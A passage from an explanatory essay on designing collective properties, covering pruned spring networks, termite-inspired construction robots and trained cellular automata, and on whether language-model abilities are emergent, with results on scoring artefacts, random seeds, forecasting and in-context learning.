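- they have a search that reaches such a setting after a number of tests they can afford.

Testing a setting includes checking that it works reliably. If the system involves chance, one successful run is little evidence of this. Under a formula given by Li and colleagues, a designer needs 2,995 independent runs, all successful, to be 95 per cent confident that the system works at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If the simulator is inaccurate, the designer also has to test the real system.

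A rule that correctly classifies three-quarters of random rings of 149 cells meets all three conditions. The goal of a single two-state rule that classifies every ring correctly fails the first, because no such rule exists. A "lifelike" rule fails the second until someone defines the word, and a rule that can be found only by checking 2⁵¹² candidates one by one fails the third. Knowing that a property is weakly emergent does not show whether it meets these conditions, so a claim that it can be designed needs separate evidence.

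## Materials, robots and cellular automata designed for a collective property

In a few kinds of system, engineers have chosen a collective property first and then set the components to produce it. Some of the clearest evidence that this can be done comes from networks of springs.

### Choosing how a network of springs deforms

Unlike a rubber band, an auxetic material gets thicker when stretched. It can do this even if none of its parts would thicken when stretched on its own.

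Whether a material is auxetic depends on two kinds of stiffness. The bulk modulus, *B*, measures how strongly it resists even pressure from all sides. The shear modulus, *G*, measures how strongly it resists a change of shape, as when someone pushes the top of a jelly sideways. Together they fix the Poisson ratio, the amount by which the material narrows as a fraction of the amount by which it stretches. In *d* dimensions this is

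*ν* = (*d* − 2*G*/*B*) / (*d*(*d* − 1) + 2*G*/*B*).

In three dimensions, Poisson's ratio is ½ when *G*/*B* is zero and falls towards −1 as *G*/*B* grows. A material with a negative Poisson's ratio is auxetic.

Goodrich, Liu and Nagel (2015), in *Tuning by pruning*, push this ratio to either extreme by removing bonds from a simulated network. To make the network, they pack soft spheres into a box at random until the forces balance, then replace each contact with a spring, which serves as a bond. Bonds vary widely in how much they contribute to *B* and to *G*, and a bond that contributes a lot to one modulus is hardly more likely than any other bond to contribute a lot to the other.

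Repeatedly removing the bond that contributes most to *B*, and recalculating all the contributions after each removal, raises *G*/*B*. *B* collapses, while *G* falls only as fast as it would if bonds were removed at random. Removing the bonds that contribute least to *B* lowers the ratio. From the same starting network, the two methods gave ratios more than 16 orders of magnitude apart after removing less than 2 per cent of the bonds. Both extremes are possible with the same number of bonds removed, so the difference comes from which bonds are removed.

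This would not work in a simple crystal, where all the bonds contribute about equally. Removing any of them lowers both moduli and leaves their ratio almost unchanged.

One variant, removing the bonds that contribute least to *G*, failed to make even the disordered networks auxetic, although it should have weakened *B* while preserving *G*. *Role of local response in manipulating the elastic properties of disordered solids* (2017) explains that a bond's contribution to the stiffness is a poor predictor of how much stiffness the network loses without it. For example, two springs of stiffness 1 joined end to end have a combined stiffness of ½. Each spring contributes ¼, but cutting either one reduces the stiffness to zero. Removing the bonds whose loss would reduce *G* least did make the networks auxetic.

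### Making a distant part of the network move

In many proteins, a molecule that binds at one site changes the activity of a distant site. Biologists call this allostery. In *Designing allostery-inspired response in mechanical networks*, Rocks, Pashine and colleagues (2016) built a mechanical version, a spring network in which pulling on one part moves another.

They measured the response by a ratio of strains, where strain is the fractional change in the distance between two nodes (the points where bonds meet). If the ratio, *η*, is 1, pulling two "source" nodes 1 per cent further apart also moves two "target" nodes 1 per cent further apart. If it is −1, the target nodes move 1 per cent closer together. Before any pruning, *η* averaged about 0.2 in their two-dimensional networks. The pruning loop works as follows:

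1. Choose the source nodes, the target nodes and the wanted ratio, *η*\*.
2. Calculate how far every bond stretches when the source nodes move apart, and from this the present value of *η*.
3. For each bond, calculate what *η* would be without it. Rule out any bond whose removal would leave part of the network floppy.
4. Remove the bond that brings *η* closest to *η*\*.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when *η* is within 1 per cent of *η*\*, or when no removal improves it.

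Step 3 would be slow if it meant solving the whole network again for each of 400 bonds. In the simplest case, where all the springs are equally stiff, a formula avoids this. Removing bond *i* changes the stretches of the bonds by

Δ*e* = *C*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / (1 − |*C*ᵢ|²).

Here *e*ᵢ is the current stretch of bond *i*, and *C*ᵢ is a list of numbers, one per bond, that depends only on the network's structure. |*C*ᵢ|² is the sum of their squares. For two equal springs side by side, both numbers are ½, so |*C*ᵢ|² is also ½. The formula then adds *e*ᵢ to the stretch, doubling it, as expected when one spring has to carry the load of two. Step 3 rules out bonds whose load no other bonds can take over, for which |*C*ᵢ|² is 1 and the formula divides by zero.

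In one network of 407 bonds, removing six gave a ratio of 1, and removing a different but overlapping set of six gave −1. There are about six trillion ways to choose six bonds from 407, but the loop needs only about 2,400 tests because it chooses the bonds one at a time.

Rocks and colleagues removed, on average, about five bonds out of 400 in two-dimensional networks and four out of 740 in three-dimensional ones. For ratios between −1 and 1, the loop failed in less than 2 per cent of the two-dimensional networks and less than 1 per cent of the three-dimensional ones. It failed more often for much larger ratios, and in networks that had barely more bonds than they needed to stay rigid. They also made a network in which one source controlled three targets with ratios of 1, 2 and −1.

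They then cut the first network out of a sheet of silicone rubber and measured a ratio of 1.00 ± 0.01. The result could have differed from the calculation, which ignores the fact that rubber struts resist bending where they meet. They made the struts thinner at the ends to reduce this effect. The designed responses survived deformations beyond the range of the theory in "a significant fraction" of the networks they built. The theory also leaves out temperature, which matters in proteins.

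An experimenter cannot test removing every bond in a physical network, so Pashine (2021), in *Local rules for fabricating allosteric networks*, uses the stresses in the bonds to choose which ones to remove. *Epistatic pathways in evolvable mechanical networks* (2024) describes one such procedure, which strains the source and the target separately, records the stress in each bond both times, and removes the bond with the largest product of the two stresses. Repeating this raises the response past a chosen threshold, but its exact final value is left to chance.

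Zu, Desai and Goodrich (2024), in *Fully independent response in disordered solids*, ask how many properties can be designed at once. They use a table with a row for each property, showing how much each adjustable parameter changes it. If no row is a combination of the others, a designer can choose small changes to all the properties independently. They found that the mechanical properties of disordered solids met this condition in every setting they examined, provided there were at least as many parameters as properties. The result does not show that every combination of large changes is possible.

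In some materials, the particles can also rearrange themselves during training. *Learning Associations in Reconfigurable Particle Packings via Local Cyclic Driving* (2026) finds that a desired response can be easy, intermediate or hard to obtain in such a material, depending on how well it fits how the material would respond without training.

Spring networks support the design argument less than they seem to. For small deformations, a set of linear equations gives the final shape without tracking the nodes as they move. This is a short-cut derivation, so the response is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. Rocks and colleagues also adjusted every bond's stiffness by gradient descent, which was less efficient but can handle large deformations that the linear equations do not cover.

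### Robots that build to order

Termites build mounds without a supervisor by responding to changes that other termites have made to their surroundings. The Wyss Institute's *robotic construction crew needs no foreman* describes this as a kind of implicit communication called stigmergy. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) applies the same idea to small robots that carry and climb foam bricks. The collective property is the finished building, which a user specifies in advance.

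Every robot always follows the same rule, but each building has its own plan, which a computer program works out before construction starts and gives to all the robots. For each site on the ground, the plan gives the intended height of the brick stack and the direction in which robots may travel between that site and each of its neighbours.

The program has to produce a plan the robots can carry out. They can climb only one brick at a time and cannot force a brick into a gap between two others. The program therefore assigns the directions row by row, starting at a "seed" brick. If the directions form a loop, or if robots could not enter and leave some site, it goes back and tries another direction. It either finds a valid plan or shows that none exists for that seed. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of sites, but it is much shorter for typical buildings.

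A robot that is carrying a brick may add it to the site where it stands if three conditions hold:

- the stack there is below its planned height;
- every site that leads into it is either higher or finished;
- every site that it leads to is at the same height, unless the plan puts a step there that is too high to climb.

The robot moves on to the next site and puts the brick down behind itself. The table shows the rule applied to three sites in a row, starting with the seed, with planned heights of 1, 2 and 1.

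| Brick | Heights before | Where the robot puts it | Heights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | Middle | 1, 1, 0 |
| Second | 1, 1, 0 | End | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third | 1, 1, 1 | Middle | 1, 2, 1 |

The second robot reaches the middle site first, and that site still needs a brick. The third condition prevents the robot from adding one, because that would create a two-brick drop that no robot could climb down to reach the empty site beyond.

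Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following this rule will complete the building correctly. Part of the proof shows that the robots never reach a point where bricks are missing but the rule forbids adding any. If they did, each unfinished site would be blocked by a neighbour that is also unfinished. A blocking neighbour that comes later on the route is lower than the site it blocks, and one that comes earlier is at the same height. A chain of blocked sites can therefore only go down or, at the same height, back towards the seed. Since the plan has no loops, the chain must end at an unfinished site that is not blocked, where a robot can add a brick.

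The theorem holds if robots sense and move correctly, bricks stay where robots put them, and robots keep far enough apart not to interfere with one another. The order in which the bricks arrive can differ from run to run. The final shape is not weakly emergent either, because the proof establishes it without a simulation.

Users can also specify the general character of a layout instead of its exact shape. One version of the rule produces branching paths, and the user sets the probability that a robot starts a new branch at the end of a path. The layout differs each time but keeps the same general character.

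To see how well real robots meet the assumptions, the researchers had one robot build a three-brick staircase ten times over four hours. It picked up a brick on all 36 attempts and made 236 of 240 turns correctly (98 per cent). Each staircase took about 24 turns, so if errors are independent, about one staircase in three will include a bad turn. A person corrected small errors by hand. After six larger errors, the researchers had to put the robot back on the ground and reset it. One of these was caused by dust on a sensor, and another by a misalignment that made the robot fall off.

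The robots' rule does not depend on how many robots there are, and in that sense the Wyss Institute is right that a robot that breaks down does not affect the others. But Werfel and colleagues list complete breakdowns and misaligned bricks among the rare, serious failures that robots would need new abilities to handle. They expect such failures to be inevitable in a large enough system.

### Growing a picture from a single cell

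Designers of cellular automata usually have no equations or proof that gives the final pattern, so they have to rely on simulation. Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, wanted a rule that would grow a chosen picture, such as a lizard, from one cell. They used a neural cellular automaton, whose micro-rule is a small neural network. Each cell holds 16 numbers. Four set its colour and whether it is alive, and the other 12 have no fixed meaning, so cells can use them to send signals. Every cell uses the same network, which has about 8,000 adjustable parameters. At each step, about half the cells, chosen at random, update themselves from their own numbers and those of their eight neighbours.

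Mordvintsev and colleagues ran a cellular automaton from a single cell, compared the result with a target picture and adjusted the rule's parameters by gradient descent. This produced rules that grew the picture. But when they left the automaton running longer than it had run in training, some patterns died out, others kept growing and a few were almost stable.

They fixed this by starting most runs from a pool of 1,024 earlier results instead of always from a single cell, so that the rule also had to preserve an existing picture. Some of the resulting rules could also repair damage, and the lizard did this quite well without being trained to. To make repair reliable, they erased random circles from some of the starting pictures. The new rules also coped better with rectangular holes, which had not occurred in training.

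Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, compared the three kinds of training, which they call "grow", "persist" and "regenerate". They trained ten models in each way, five to draw a flower and five to draw a heart. Training runs lasted between 64 and 96 steps. The last two columns give the average share of the damage-caused error that the models removed within 80 steps. A minus sign means the error grew.

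| Training | Correct at 96 steps | Still recognisably on target at 4,096 steps | Flower repair | Heart repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | −46% | −46% |
| Persist | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | −7% | 4% |
| Regenerate | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 85% | 99% |

All 30 models passed the same test at 96 steps, but the results didn't predict how differently the models would behave later. The test covered only part of what a person would mean by "a rule that draws a flower". When the designers included persistence and repair in the training, they got those properties too. The study covers only two pictures and one type of network, but the differences are large.

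The search for rules can also fail. When Zuo and colleagues made every cell update at every step during persist training, only three of ten models passed the 96-step test, compared with all ten when random cells updated. Most of the failures ended as an empty grid. Four further attempts with smaller adjustments to the parameters all succeeded, so the original search had missed rules that worked. The random updates mattered mainly for training, since all ten models trained with them kept their picture for 4,096 steps when every cell updated each time.

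In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) trained three models to grow and maintain a picture of a green gecko. All three looked stable, but the numbers in their cells kept making very small oscillations. These differed markedly between models. One model mostly moved in a slow spiral, while another followed a much more complex path. Large amounts of damage could also push a model into a separate pattern of behaviour. By the definitions used here, the gecko is designed and the oscillations are spontaneous, because nobody specified them.

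Training neural cellular automata takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store every step of a run to work backwards through it. According to *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (2026), this and the slow spread of information from cell to cell largely confined early versions to toy problems. A training method that uses less memory has since made larger tasks possible.

### Learning a rule made of logic gates

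The cells in these automata hold continuous numbers, so gradient descent can train them. *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train cells that hold only 0s and 1s, like those in the Game of Life. Their micro-rule is a circuit of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and returns one, which allows 16 possible kinds of gate.

During training, a smooth formula replaces each gate. For inputs *a* and *b*, "and" becomes *ab*, and "exclusive or", which returns 1 when exactly one input is 1, becomes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. When each input is 0 or 1, the formulas give the same outputs as the real gates. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, "and" gives 0.18 and "exclusive or" gives 0.74. Each place in the circuit starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 kinds of gate, and gradient descent adjusts the weights. When training ends, the kind with the most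 weight at each place becomes the permanent gate there.

The researchers first trained a circuit on all 512 arrangements of a cell and its eight neighbours in the Game of Life. It learned the rule perfectly with 336 active gates, and gliders appeared when it was run on larger grids. This is a good test of the method but not an example of designing a collective property, because the researchers specified the micro-rule and the gliders followed from it.

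The next target was a collective pattern, a chequerboard of 16 by 16 cells that had to form from a random start within 20 steps. The circuit that produced it needed only five gates after the researchers removed unused parts. It also worked on a grid four times as wide and high, given four times as many steps. When the researchers switched off a large block of cells, the pattern held elsewhere, and when they switched the block back on, the pattern repaired itself. They had not trained the circuit to handle larger grids or damage. The pattern also spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the set-up favoured that direction.

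A lizard outline of 20 by 20 cells took 577 gates. The components have to store an irregular shape, while a short local rule produces a chequerboard, so some collective properties take much more to specify in the components than others.

Miotti and colleagues suggest that their method can find local rules for an arbitrary task. The difficulty of finding such rules held back earlier computers based on cellular automata. Three small pictures and a copy of a known rule are weak evidence that the method works for arbitrary tasks. Miotti and colleagues also say that training is numerically unstable, needs extensive adjustment and is still hard to extend to larger tasks.

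### What the successful designs needed

| | Spring networks | Building robots | Learned automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | A stiffness or strain ratio | The height of every stack | The difference from a picture |
| Cheap test | Yes, by linear equations | Yes, for a plan; slow for real robots | Yes for small grids, but training uses much memory |
| Components the designer can set separately | Yes, if bonds differ and there are some to spare | Yes, within what robots can climb and carry | Yes, the parameters or gates of one shared rule |
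| Tolerance of error | High in the rubber networks tested | Low without human help | High for the kinds of damage used in training |

Removing one of these conditions causes a recognisable kind of failure. An incomplete target gave flowers that passed the test at 96 steps but had drifted off target by step 4,096. Pashine had no quick way to test every bond in the laboratory and had to use local stresses instead. Removing bonds from a crystal cannot change one modulus without changing the other, and a network that is only just rigid has few bonds that can be safely removed. Without tolerance of error, one of the robots fell off its staircase even though its rule was correct.

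The cases also differ in what a designer learns from a failed search. If the robots' planning program finds no plan, the user knows that no valid plan exists for that seed and can change the building or start it somewhere else. If pruning stops at the wrong ratio, a suitable network may not exist, or the loop may have removed the wrong bond several steps earlier. An empty grid at the end of training is equally ambiguous until someone retrains with different settings, as Zuo and colleagues did.

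## In what sense the abilities of language models are emergent

Premise 4 of the design argument is that the abilities of AI models are weakly emergent. Many researchers call these abilities emergent, but few mean it in Bedau's sense, so their use of the word is not evidence for the premise. They use it in at least three other ways.

### Three meanings of "emergent ability"

Some people call an ability emergent if nobody programmed it. CSET points out that programmers never give a language model a rule such as "the verb 'bring' requires an object". They write the procedure that adjusts the weights, then test the trained model to find out what it can do. CSET therefore calls a model's abilities "discovered, not designed", and accepts that every ability of every neural network is emergent in this sense.

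However, an ability can be designed without being programmed. Suppose a company wants a model that translates Welsh, and trains it on Welsh texts and their translations until it passes a test. The company has designed this ability, just as the farmer designed the higher milk yield, even though nobody programmed the mechanism behind it.

Other people use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In the paper's examples, scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent.

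The same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. They suggest that PaLM may have had better training data or a better architecture. Havlík has a more basic objection to defining emergence by size. If people had only built large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, so no ability would count as emergent, even though the abilities would have come about in the same way.

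In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell use "emergence" in a stricter sense, for cases where success at a task comes with a new, compressed description inside the network. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would require similar high-level variables that predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights. Test scores alone cannot show that a model has such variables.

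One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose legal moves. Nobody programmed the representation, and it did not depend on making the model larger, so OthelloGPT shows that something can be emergent in one of the three meanings but not in another.

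### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in language models' abilities come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or parts of words) and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

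| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Progress in language models looks steady when researchers count correct tokens, but when they count only perfect answers, it looks almost flat at first and then rises steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token, a measure of prediction error, falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with *N* parameters, the loss is (*N*/*c*)^*α*, where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one. The chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is e^(−*L* × loss). When answers are longer, the loss must therefore fall much further before the score rises noticeably.

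Small tests make jumps in ability look even sharper. If a model gets each token right half the time, it has about a 91 per cent chance of getting no perfect answers on a test of 100 questions with ten-token answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models in the GPT-3 family more questions on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, all the models scored above chance. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps became steady improvement.

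Multiple-choice tests can also make a gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. On a question with two options, if the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score goes from no marks to full marks. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead used the Brier score, which also reflects the model's confidence, LaMDA's jumps on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice.

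"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment designed to produce a sudden jump in measured ability. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce images and found that the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a cut-off, an "ability" appeared suddenly for some cut-offs.

The calculation with *p*¹⁰ is only approximate because errors are not independent. When adding numbers, for example, one missed carry can spoil several digits. Schaeffer and colleagues state that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that their criticism applies only to some of the claimed cases.

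In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer went further and said there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. Smooth improvement doesn't support that conclusion. Average speed on a motorway can fall smoothly as traffic gets heavier, and it may still take a simulation to find out where jams will form.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed near chance. They thought the scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only had to choose an answer. The Brier-score results partly address this objection.

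CSET also replies that a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about. It adds that researchers devised the smooth measures after seeing the jumps, and that it is much harder to choose one in advance for a complicated task, such as helping someone plan a biological attack.

Partial credit also lets a designer see which changes to the training are helping. If only perfect ten-token answers count, a model with a 50 per cent chance of getting each token right and one with a 60 per cent chance both look like failures, but their partial-credit scores differ.

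### Running a model and training a model

Whether an ability is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense depends on whether anyone could derive it from the components without a simulation, which has little to do with whether the ability appears suddenly. For a language model, there are two things to derive.

One property that may be emergent is the model's behaviour, given its weights and a prompt (the text a user gives it). The components are the artificial neurons and their weights, and the micro-rule is the weighted sum that each neuron computes. Anyone who has the weights can work out the response by running the model. Havlík notes that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic in theory, although developers usually add some randomness to the choice of tokens.

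A developer could test a model's ability to add three-digit numbers on all 900 × 900 = 810,000 pairs, but nobody could list every program that a user might ask it to write. The wording of a prompt also matters, since asking a model to think step by step can make it much better at mathematics without changing its weights. CSET concludes that tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

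We can also try to derive the weights themselves from the choices that developers make before training. These include the number and arrangement of the neurons, the training text, the random starting weights and the size of each adjustment. The micro-rule here is the training procedure, in which each weight's next value depends on its present value and on the slope of the loss, which in turn depends on the other weights. Bedau would count the training text and the random numbers as external conditions.

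Someone has to run the training to find the finished weights. Havlík's proposed word for this, "realisation", is unnecessary, because Bedau's "simulation" already covers real processes. A shortcut to the exact weights looks unlikely. Havlík cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones.

Nobody knows how to derive most abilities from the architecture and the training text without training the model. Premise 4 is therefore a well-supported conjecture for these abilities, as are most claims of weak emergence. Trends observed in earlier models do not count against it, because they are not derivations from the components.

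There are exceptions, especially among abilities that a model lacks. If a model receives only the last 1,000 tokens of each text, we can tell before training that it will not reliably name the first word of a 2,000-token text. Similarly, an empty grid in the Game of Life clearly will not produce a glider.

### What training aims at

Training uses gradient descent to solve an inverse problem whose target is a low loss, not a list of abilities. The loss on each token of the training text is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave that token before it appeared. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text. Developers specify this target in advance and choose the settings to reach it, so a low loss is a designed property.

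The text might contain "417 + 386 =" followed by "803". A model that can add will give "803" a higher probability and so have a lower loss. But suppose only one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 2 to 0. The average loss then falls by only 0.000002, so two models could have practically the same loss even though only one of them can add.

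If nobody had addition in mind, a model that learns to add in this way has acquired the ability spontaneously. But developers also design some abilities by training for them. For example, Wei and colleagues describe researchers who trained models on many tasks phrased as instructions so that the models would follow new instructions too. A single model can therefore have both designed and spontaneous abilities.

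The loss is a better guide to abilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to equal loss have similar ranges of abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. But the relation is not always predictable, and a lower loss sometimes goes with a worse score. A developer who wants a particular ability may therefore have to change the data as well as lower the loss.

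### Knowledge in and knowledge out

Krakauer and colleagues question whether training is the kind of process that can produce emergence. They distinguish two kinds of emergence by where the complexity comes from.

In "knowledge-out" emergence, large numbers of simple, nearly identical components produce complex behaviour by following simple rules. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond. Nobody designed or selected the atoms to have that effect.

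In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in structure from complicated surroundings. Brains do this, and so do language models. Training adjusts each of a model's weights on a vast amount of human writing, so some of what looks new in the model may already have been in the text. Krakauer and colleagues argue that if training has in effect "programmed" an ability, people should hesitate to call it emergent. Even a sudden improvement may not be emergence, because an ordinary program can also fail until its last part is in place.

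They also doubt the comparison between jumps in ability and changes such as water freezing. Temperature is a single number, while a model's "scale" covers billions of weights and a huge, varied text. It is also unclear whether the whole network reorganises when a score jumps. They do not rule out knowledge-in emergence, and they count bird flocking as an example, but they want evidence of both the high-level pattern and its underlying mechanism.

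Havlík thinks neural networks show genuine emergence of the kind found in physics, chemistry and biology. He points to their sensitivity to the starting weights and to "grokking". A network that has memorised its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones sometimes begins to get the new ones right much later in training, although its size has not changed. Havlík suggests this may be a transition from memorising to understanding, and he denies that anyone could deduce it from a detailed description of each neuron.

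These similarities support premise 4 by making a short-cut derivation less likely. They do not show that a network has the simple high-level laws that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, like those of a fluid. But their objection does not affect premise 4, because Bedau's definition does not depend on how the components got their settings.

The distinction between the two kinds of emergence matters more when a model's abilities are called "spontaneous". A model learns arithmetic mostly from text that people wrote, so the knowledge has a human source. But someone who wrote out a sum on a web page was not specifying what a future model should be able to do.

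### Forecasting abilities from smaller training runs

Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it, but past guesses have often been wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the major changes GPT-3's developers had proposed.

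An approximate or statistical forecast would be enough for most purposes, and such forecasts work well for the loss. Scores on particular tasks are harder to predict, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes forecasts of them as "substantially noisier and less reliable". Training after the main run makes these scores even harder to predict, because it can produce large differences between models that used similar amounts of computing.

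Some recent methods do better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts a model's benchmark score directly from its training budget. Its evidence comes from 130 experiments on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a language model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. No single curve fits every task, because some scores level off and others get worse as models grow.

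These are good results for planning, but the error on the one task a developer cares about can be large even when the average error is low. A method that relies on earlier scores is also likely to be less useful for an ability that has not begun to appear.

### The same training with different random seeds

Part of the uncertainty comes from the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they cannot tell how much the outcome depends on the seed.

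Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs doing well on the longer numbers and others failing. In a similar experiment on counting, performance jumped suddenly with model size for one seed and followed a nearly straight line for another.

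A gradual change in the chance of success can produce a sudden jump in results. Suppose that 10, 40, 70 and 95 per cent of training runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. If a researcher trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. The jump between the second and third models is real, but it might occur at a different size if the researcher repeated the experiment.

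The models also needed a minimum size to succeed at all. Models with a single layer of neurons failed however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had enough layers. But the first successes came at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate the minimum.

Zhao and colleagues found two clusters even when they used a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation. They also found two clusters in a larger language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced part of this model with random weights in 80 different ways and trained each version on news articles mixed with 10 per cent multiple-choice questions. Some versions relearned how to give a valid answer and others did not, although their training losses did not split this way. When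 they used a model three times as large, all the versions scored around chance or better. Retraining part of a model 80 times takes much less computation than training 80 models from scratch, but it may not show the full effect of the seed.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during training. It covers five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the seed.

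The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Only one token was involved, so multiplying probabilities cannot explain the jump. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. When they copied the attention patterns of a few parts of the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the new performance at once. This explains the jump at a level between single neurons and the whole model, a level that Havlík overlooks.

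They also trained small models to predict cellular automata. With rows of 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps, although models could learn the same kind of rule on shorter rows. When the researchers steered attention towards the relevant neighbouring cells, the models began to learn almost immediately. Evidently there were weights that could do the task, but ordinary training had not produced them in that time.

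These models are small and the tasks simple, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way. If they do, a developer who wants to produce an ability reliably needs to know how often training succeeds. Even if ten out of ten runs succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

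## Producing and removing abilities through training

GPT-3 could often perform a new task when its prompt included a few worked examples, even though its weights did not change. Nobody had trained it to learn this way, an ability called in-context learning. Researchers later set out to produce the ability in small models, so that they could change one thing about the training at a time and see when it appeared.

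### What makes a model learn from its prompt

Chan, Santoro and colleagues varied the training data of a 12-layer transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by storing the labels in its weights or, if the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, by using the label shown there.

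The researchers used two tests to tell whether a model was using the prompt or its memory of training. In the first, the prompt contained four labelled examples of each of two characters that had never occurred in training. The labels were assigned at random, so the model could only use the prompt or guess, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In the second, the model had to label a ninth character that came from the training set but did not appear earlier in the sequence, so only memory could help.

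The most important factor was whether the data were "bursty", with the same items turning up in clusters. A rare surname, for instance, may appear ten times in one news story and in no other story that month. In the bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times. As the share of bursty sequences rose, the models got better at learning from the prompt and worse at remembering the characters from training. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, and so did using more varied drawings of each character. Learning from the prompt required both bursty data and a large number of characters.

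Chan and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the unwanted loss of memory. They made the frequency of the *x*th most common character proportional to 1/*x*^*α*. When *α* was 0, all characters were equally common and the models learned only from the prompt, and when *α* was large, the models relied on memory. At *α* = 1 the models did both well, although they remembered only the common characters. With 12,800 characters and *α* = 1, the ten most common make up about 29 per cent of the data. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow the same pattern as *α* = 1.

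The architecture also mattered. Recurrent networks, an older design, never beat chance on the first test, although Chan and colleagues matched them to the transformer in depth and number of parameters and tried many training settings. In transformers, the ability sometimes appeared early and then faded as training continued, so a developer would also need to know when to stop training.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues varied the number of different tasks in the training data. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The prompt gave up to 16 examples of an input *x* and an output *y*, where *y* was *w*·*x* plus random noise. The model had to predict the next output.

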